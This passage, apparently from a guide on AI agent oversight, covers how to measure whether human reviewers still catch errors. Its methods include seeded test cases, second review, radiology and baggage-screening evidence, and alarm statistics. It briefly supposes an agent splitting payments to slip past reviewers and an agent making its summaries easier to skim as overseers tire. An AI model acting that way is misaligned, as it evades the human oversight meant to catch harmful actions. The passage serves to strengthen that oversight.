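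A reviewer flagged by a similarity check needs to see the matching texts, the relevant cases and the method's expected rate of false matches. Without these, an honest reviewer can't point out an innocent explanation, such as that both rationales came from last year's training manual. The investigator should not manage the reviewer, own the agent or have a stake in the outcome.

ACM followed most of these steps in its final investigation. It screened committee members for conflicts, hired outside lawyers and investigators, and invited the people implicated to provide evidence in their defence. It required "clear and convincing" proof before penalising anyone. The committee suspected that there was further wrongdoing and that some people had been less than candid, but the evidence was too weak to attribute either to specific individuals. Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban,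 and those found guilty could appeal.

An inquiry also has to distinguish breaking a rule from intending to deceive. Agarwal and colleagues had a person check every flagged review and stated that they were not judging its quality or the reviewer's intentions. They still penalized 398 of the reviewers by rejecting 497 papers submitted by or with them. They could do so because these reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI. A company that has never told its reviewers whether they may use AI to write their reasons has much weaker grounds for punishing them.

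If the inquiry finds an innocent explanation, the company should remove the flag from the reviewer's record. It should also add the wording to the baseline or correct the summary that caused the match. Otherwise the software will keep flagging the same honest people, and whoever checks the matches may start to dismiss matches without reading them.

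## Measuring whether reviewers still catch errors

Caps, rotation, panels and similarity checks are meant to keep reviewers effective, but a company can tell whether they work only if it knows its reviewers' catch rate. The review software already records every verdict and its time, so managers can easily look at override rates, minutes per case and runs of approvals instead. However, these figures depend on which cases arrive as well as on how well people review them.

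### Why the logged figures mislead

Let *p* be the share of escalated cases that are harmful, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of harmless cases they wrongly block. The override rate is then

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The log contains only the total, and very different reviewers can produce the same one.

| Harmful cases in the queue | Catch rate | Harmless cases blocked | Override rate |
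|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 2% |

The approval rate has the same problem, since it is the share of cases that reviewers don't override. This is why Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether reviewing was laxer or the code was better.

The override rate can also change when the reviewer doesn't. If a better guard stops escalating half of the harmless cases, the harmful share of the queue and a perfect reviewer's override rate both nearly double. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the cases reaching people can change while the interface stays the same.

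Runs of approvals also depend heavily on how many cases in the queue deserve rejection. If 2 percent do, a perfect reviewer has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of approving 50 in a row. Someone who approves everything is certain to do so, which is only 2.7 times the perfect reviewer's chance. If 10 percent deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer's chance falls to 0.5 percent, and the same run is nearly 200 times as likely from someone who approves everything. In our invoice queue, where harmful cases are rarer than in either example, an alarm set at 50 approvals would soon go off for everyone.

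Time per case is most useful at the extremes. A reviewer who approves a ten-page case after three seconds hasn't read it. A two-minute review is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may be an expert who knows where to look or may be answering email with the case open. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. The second sign is more useful, since reviewers may reasonably speed up when the agent improves. If our reviewer spends 40 seconds on both a €90 repeat payment and a change of bank details, someone should ask why.

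### Radiologists who overrode an AI tool

Reviewers can have a low override rate and still review well. Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, used an AI tool from Aidoc to look for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs). Its researchers published a study of 32,501 scans in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. According to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, the radiologists and the tool disagreed on about 2 percent of the scans. Specialists in chest imaging re-examined these scans and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7 percent of them. The figure was 85.6 percent where only the AI had reported a clot and 89.8 percent where only the radiologist had.

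Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the study design that the researchers presented at a 2024 conference. They looked back at scans the network had processed routinely between September 2021 and February 2023. They took each radiologist's yes-or-no finding from a required field in the report, checked it against software analysis of the report's text, and resolved discrepancies by hand. The radiologists had the AI's result when they made their diagnosis. The experts' verdicts on the disagreements served as the reference standard.

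At that stage, the researchers counted the radiologists as right in only 77 percent of 708 disagreements. The published figures imply that the number of disagreements in which the AI was counted as right later fell from 163 to about 80, although the number of scans and the overall agreement rate hardly changed. The share of overrides counted as correct evidently depends a good deal on how experts settle the disputed cases.

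If the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, they agreed, so the scan would not have gone to the experts. The published sensitivity of 99.2 percent for radiologists with AI therefore probably leaves out such clots.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites the study in support of human oversight because people were right nearly nine times in ten when they overrode the tool. But a reviewer can be right in most of their overrides and still override far too rarely. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a reviewer overrides it 22 times, 20 of them correctly. The reviewer is right in 91 percent of the overrides but has caught only 20 percent of the errors.

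The Northwell radiologists did better than that, since they found the 15 percent of confirmed clots that the algorithm missed. They also interpreted the scans themselves, but someone approving an agent's payment may see only a summary.

When a person and an AI disagree, the person isn't always right. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' reports with an AI tool's output for 3,316 patients and found 95 disagreements. Re-examination showed that the reports had missed clots in 60 patients and the AI had missed them in 23. In 46 of those 60 patients, the missed clots involved only very small arteries.

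A falling override rate is equally hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or had less time to question it.

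### Test images in baggage screening

Seeded cases avoid this ambiguity because the company knows the right answer in advance. Seeding also supplies harmful cases faster than the queue does. The company learns about every seeded case that a reviewer misses, whereas it may never discover a real harmful case that a reviewer approved.

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way during normal work. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this gives screeners regular feedback. It also makes threats less rare, which should help screeners notice them. The airport can also calculate a hit rate, the share of projected threats that screeners detect. The rate was 88 percent at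 the European airport they studied, and other studies found rates between about 80 and 90 percent.

Screeners' hit rate on projected threats is a good predictor of their hit rate on real threats only if the two kinds of threat look alike. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. By their ratings, 24 percent of such images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or sat at an odd angle to the objects around it. In 26 percent, the scene was implausible. Screeners had earlier given the example of a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

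Of the images, 34 percent had at least one of these problems. The share was 65 percent when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it used a bag or suitcase. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 88 percent would mean they caught about 82 percent of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but should produce fewer unrealistic images. They also warn that screeners could start looking for signs of a test instead of for weapons.

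### Making a good seeded case

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests seeding the review queue with invented failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses. A simple way to make a realistic seed is to copy a genuine case and change one fact. Our company could take a regular supplier's invoice from last year and change the last four digits of the bank account number. The rest of the case has to support the checks reviewers normally make. If they compare the account number with an earlier invoice, that invoice must be there and show the old number. If they telephone the supplier, someone running the test has to answer.

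Before using its seeds, the company could show pairs of cases, one real and one seeded, to people it doesn't plan to test. If they can pick out the seed much more than half the time, something is giving it away.

The seeds should also vary in difficulty, and the mixture should stay the same from month to month. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of easy seeds and 50 percent of hard ones. With 15 easy and five hard seeds, the expected catch rate is 84 percent. With five easy and 15 hard ones, it is 61 percent, although the reviewer hasn't changed. To estimate difficulty, Riz à Porta and colleagues divided the number of times screeners had missed each stored threat by the number of times it had appeared, which averaged about 376. A company with four reviewers would need trials with other people or expert judgment.

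A seed must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. It is safest if the payment system itself refuses anything marked as a test, whatever the reviewer decides. If only the review screen stops approved seeds, a fault there could send real money. Rejecting a seed can also do damage, for instance by putting a genuine supplier on a blocklist, so the company has to keep seeds out of supplier records, fraud reports and any data that the guard or the agent learns from.

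Reviewers should know that the company uses seeded cases, but not when one will arrive. In interviews, nine airport screeners all told Riz à Porta and colleagues that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay, revealed a test. A review queue offers more clues, since seeds might always arrive on the hour, come from the same agent or lack a matching record in another system. Reviewers also talk to each other, so a seed that one has seen may no longer surprise the others. The list of seeds should be hidden from reviewers but open to auditors, who must be able to tell test decisions from real ones.

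The company must also decide where in the pipeline to place its seeds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that their automated monitors and staff miss. It also reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. If Anthropic chose those 50 at random, a person would see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged seeds. Seeds placed at the start of such a pipeline therefore mostly test the monitors, so a company that wants to test its reviewers has to put seeds directly into their queue.

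Seeds take up reviewers' time as well. At one seed per shift, each of our reviewers sees about 20 a month and spends two minutes a day on them, since a seed is one case out of the day's 210. Putting all 20 into one shift would take 40 minutes, nearly a tenth of the day. Either way, seeds should count towards the reviewer's rate cap. A reviewer who believes they have found fraud may spend far longer than two minutes contacting the bank and warning colleagues, so the software should reveal that the case was a test as soon as it has recorded the verdict.

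### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose a good reviewer catches 90 percent of seeded cases, and the company raises an alarm when someone misses at least five out of 20. If the cases are equally difficult and the misses are independent, the probability that a good reviewer sets off the alarm is

1 − Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20−*k*), with *k* running from 0 to 4,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 20. The result is about 4 percent. The table compares this test with a smaller and a larger one.

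| Test | False alarm at a 90% catch rate | Alarm at an 80% catch rate | Alarm at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, alarm at 3 misses | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| 20 cases, alarm at 5 misses | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 40 cases, alarm at 8 misses | 4% | 56% | 94% |

The test with 10 cases gives more false alarms than the one with 20 and misses more reviewers whose catch rate has fallen. Even the 20-case test will probably miss a drop from 90 to 80 percent, which doubles the share of harmful actions a reviewer fails to catch. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 cases could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, so ranking reviewers by their monthly scores would mostly reflect luck.

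False alarms also add up. A good reviewer who takes the 20-case test every month has about a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With four good reviewers, the company should expect about two false alarms a year.

Pooling the results makes a decline across the whole team easier to see. If our four reviewers each judge 20 seeds, the company can set a team alarm at 13 misses out of 80. The chance of a false alarm is about 5 percent, and the alarm will go off about 84 percent of the time if every reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 80 percent. But pooling can hide one reviewer's poor results if the other three do well.

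All of these figures assume that 90 percent is a normal catch rate, which the company should check before it sets an alarm. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that. If the company's reviewers had always caught 60 percent, the 20-case alarm would go off about 95 percent of the time. The company would then learn that the review had never worked as well as it assumed, but not whether anyone had become less careful.

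### Second review of approved cases

Seeded cases test only for errors that someone thought of. If our agent starts splitting large payments into small ones that each look routine, and no seed covers this, reviewers can score 100 percent on the seeds while approving every split payment. Whoever writes the seeds may also share the team's assumptions, for example that a missing delivery note is normal.

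A second review of randomly chosen approvals can find errors that nobody already knew about. The second reviewer should come from outside the team and shouldn't know the original verdict. Adding some rejected cases to the sample helps hide that verdict and also shows how often reviewers block harmless actions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends judging historical cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, then comparing that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal load. This second review should take longer than the first, because a second reviewer with the same two minutes and the same summary will probably miss many of the same errors.

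When errors are rare, random sampling takes a long time to reveal them. Our four reviewers see 700 cases in a shift, including three or four harmful ones. If they catch 70 percent, they approve about one harmful case a day. Someone who thoroughly re-examines ten random approvals a day will find such a case about once every 66 working days.

Finding no harmful cases in a sample of approvals is also weak evidence that reviewers are doing well. If they caught nothing, one approval in 200 would be harmful, but a random sample of 300 approvals would still contain no harmful cases about 22 percent of the time. If they caught 70 percent of harmful cases, this would happen about 64 percent of the time.

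The company can find errors faster by sampling more heavily where it expects them. If the largest tenth of payments contains half of the harmful approvals, a case drawn from that tenth is five times as likely to be harmful as one drawn from all approvals. The company then has to weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate. It should also keep some of the sample fully random in case its expectations are wrong.

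Northwell runs a targeted version of second review, in which experts settle disagreements between radiologists and the AI. Carey reports that the network amends the patient's report when necessary. If the experts had also reviewed a random sample of the roughly 31,800 scans on which the radiologists and the AI agreed, they might have found clots that both had missed.

### Which signals researchers have tested

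Mitchell and colleagues and the Gradient Institute both list signals for monitoring reviewers. Their lists overlap, but the evidence behind the items differs greatly.

| Signal | Proposed by | Evidence from people reviewing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the queue, approvals an hour, escalation rate | Gradient Institute | No published test against missed errors |
| Time per case | Both | No published test against missed errors |
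| Override rate | Both | Field data from Yu and colleagues, without a measure of code quality |
| Requests for more evidence when the stakes rise | Mitchell and colleagues | None; their own new proposal |
| Changes in the agent's style as the reviewer tires | Mitchell and colleagues | None; their own new proposal |
| Share of planted errors caught | Both | Tests by Anthropic and Yan, in sessions set up for research |
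| Re-examination of past decisions | Both | No published test |
| Ability to reconstruct a finished workflow | Gradient Institute | No published test |

Planted errors therefore have the most direct support. But neither study lasted long enough to show whether planting errors in a working queue for months would reveal a reviewer's decline or help prevent it.

Some untested ideas are still worth trying. The software can easily record whether a reviewer opens the supporting documents for large payments, and a reviewer who no longer does may well have stopped checking those payments. The company could also ask a reviewer to reconstruct a completed piece of work by explaining what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. This could expose a reviewer who approves the right cases without understanding them, though it takes much longer than a seeded case.

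Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which could be a sign that the agent is adapting to weak oversight. Such a change would be hard to interpret, however, because reviewers may see different cases when they are tired.

### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the company should first look at which cases the reviewer missed and when. If most of the misses came late in the shift, a break or a lower cap on the review rate is reasonable. If they all involved altered bank details, the reviewer may need training on that kind of fraud. If colleagues missed the same cases, the fault may lie in the agent's summary, the instructions or the seeds. Reassigning the reviewer makes sense if the misses continue after these measures, or if the work doesn't suit them.

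Mitchell and colleagues also propose using missed seeds to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass an image test before they resume screening. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed recurrent training to keep detecting threats well. No comparable research exists on training reviewers of AI agents, partly because the errors they need to recognise change with each new agent.

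Changing the system is often a better remedy than telling tired reviewers to look harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists four such changes: recalibrating the monitor, narrowing what the agent may do, revising the review criteria and adding a fixed check. For example, if reviewers keep missing altered account numbers, software can compare each number with the supplier's record.

An alarm also raises doubts about decisions the reviewer has already made. A month's work at 210 cases a shift is about 4,200 cases, and reviewing them all again at two minutes each would take 140 hours. The company could begin with the largest payments it can still recover.

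Any response to an alarm has to consider the rest of the team. If one of our four reviewers goes for retraining, the other three can't keep up with the queue. Unless the company slows its agents or brings in a replacement, the extra work may tire them and set off the next alarm.

The company should also be careful about crediting retraining when a flagged reviewer improves. A good reviewer who missed five of 20 seeds by bad luck will miss two on average the next month, with or without retraining. To find out whether retraining works, the company would have to compare flagged reviewers retrained immediately with others retrained later, and a small team has too few people for that.

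### Objections to monitoring reviewers

The baggage-screening study shows that reviewers may learn to recognise tests. A company can check for this by comparing the catch rate on seeds with an estimated catch rate on real harmful cases, although that estimate will take a long time to build. If reviewers catch 90 percent of seeds but only 60 percent of comparable real cases, the seeds are probably too easy to spot. Recognising tests can also change how reviewers treat real fraud. If a reviewer sees one seed and one real harmful case per shift, half of the cases that look harmful are tests. A reviewer who assumes that a suspicious invoice is another test may reject it without warning anyone, and the fraudster can then try again with another reviewer.

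Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a reviewer who has to spend at least two minutes on each case can leave the window open without reading the case, and one who needs a higher override rate can reject harmless payments.

A reviewer can raise even the catch rate on harmful seeds by blocking everything doubtful. If that means blocking 20 percent of harmless cases, the company will hold up about 42 genuine payments per shift. The company can detect this strategy by including harmless seeds that look suspicious and counting wrong blocks as errors.

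Monitoring can also punish reviewers for a workload they didn't set. Suppose one reviewer handles 15 cases an hour and catches 90 percent of the seeded errors, while another handles 40 and catches 70 percent. The second may be less careful or may have too much to do. Swapping their loads for a month would help show which, but giving the second reviewer fewer cases straight away might be safer. Managers should see the load, the time of day and the number of seeded errors beside every catch rate, and whoever sets the load should answer for a poor team result.

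Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring methods are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. A company could reduce that risk by giving reviewers their own results, limiting who else can see them and deleting detailed timing data after a fixed period. But it can't promise that the results will never affect anyone's job, because it may have to move a reviewer who keeps missing harmful actions. It should tell reviewers before testing begins what results would lead to that decision and how they can challenge it.
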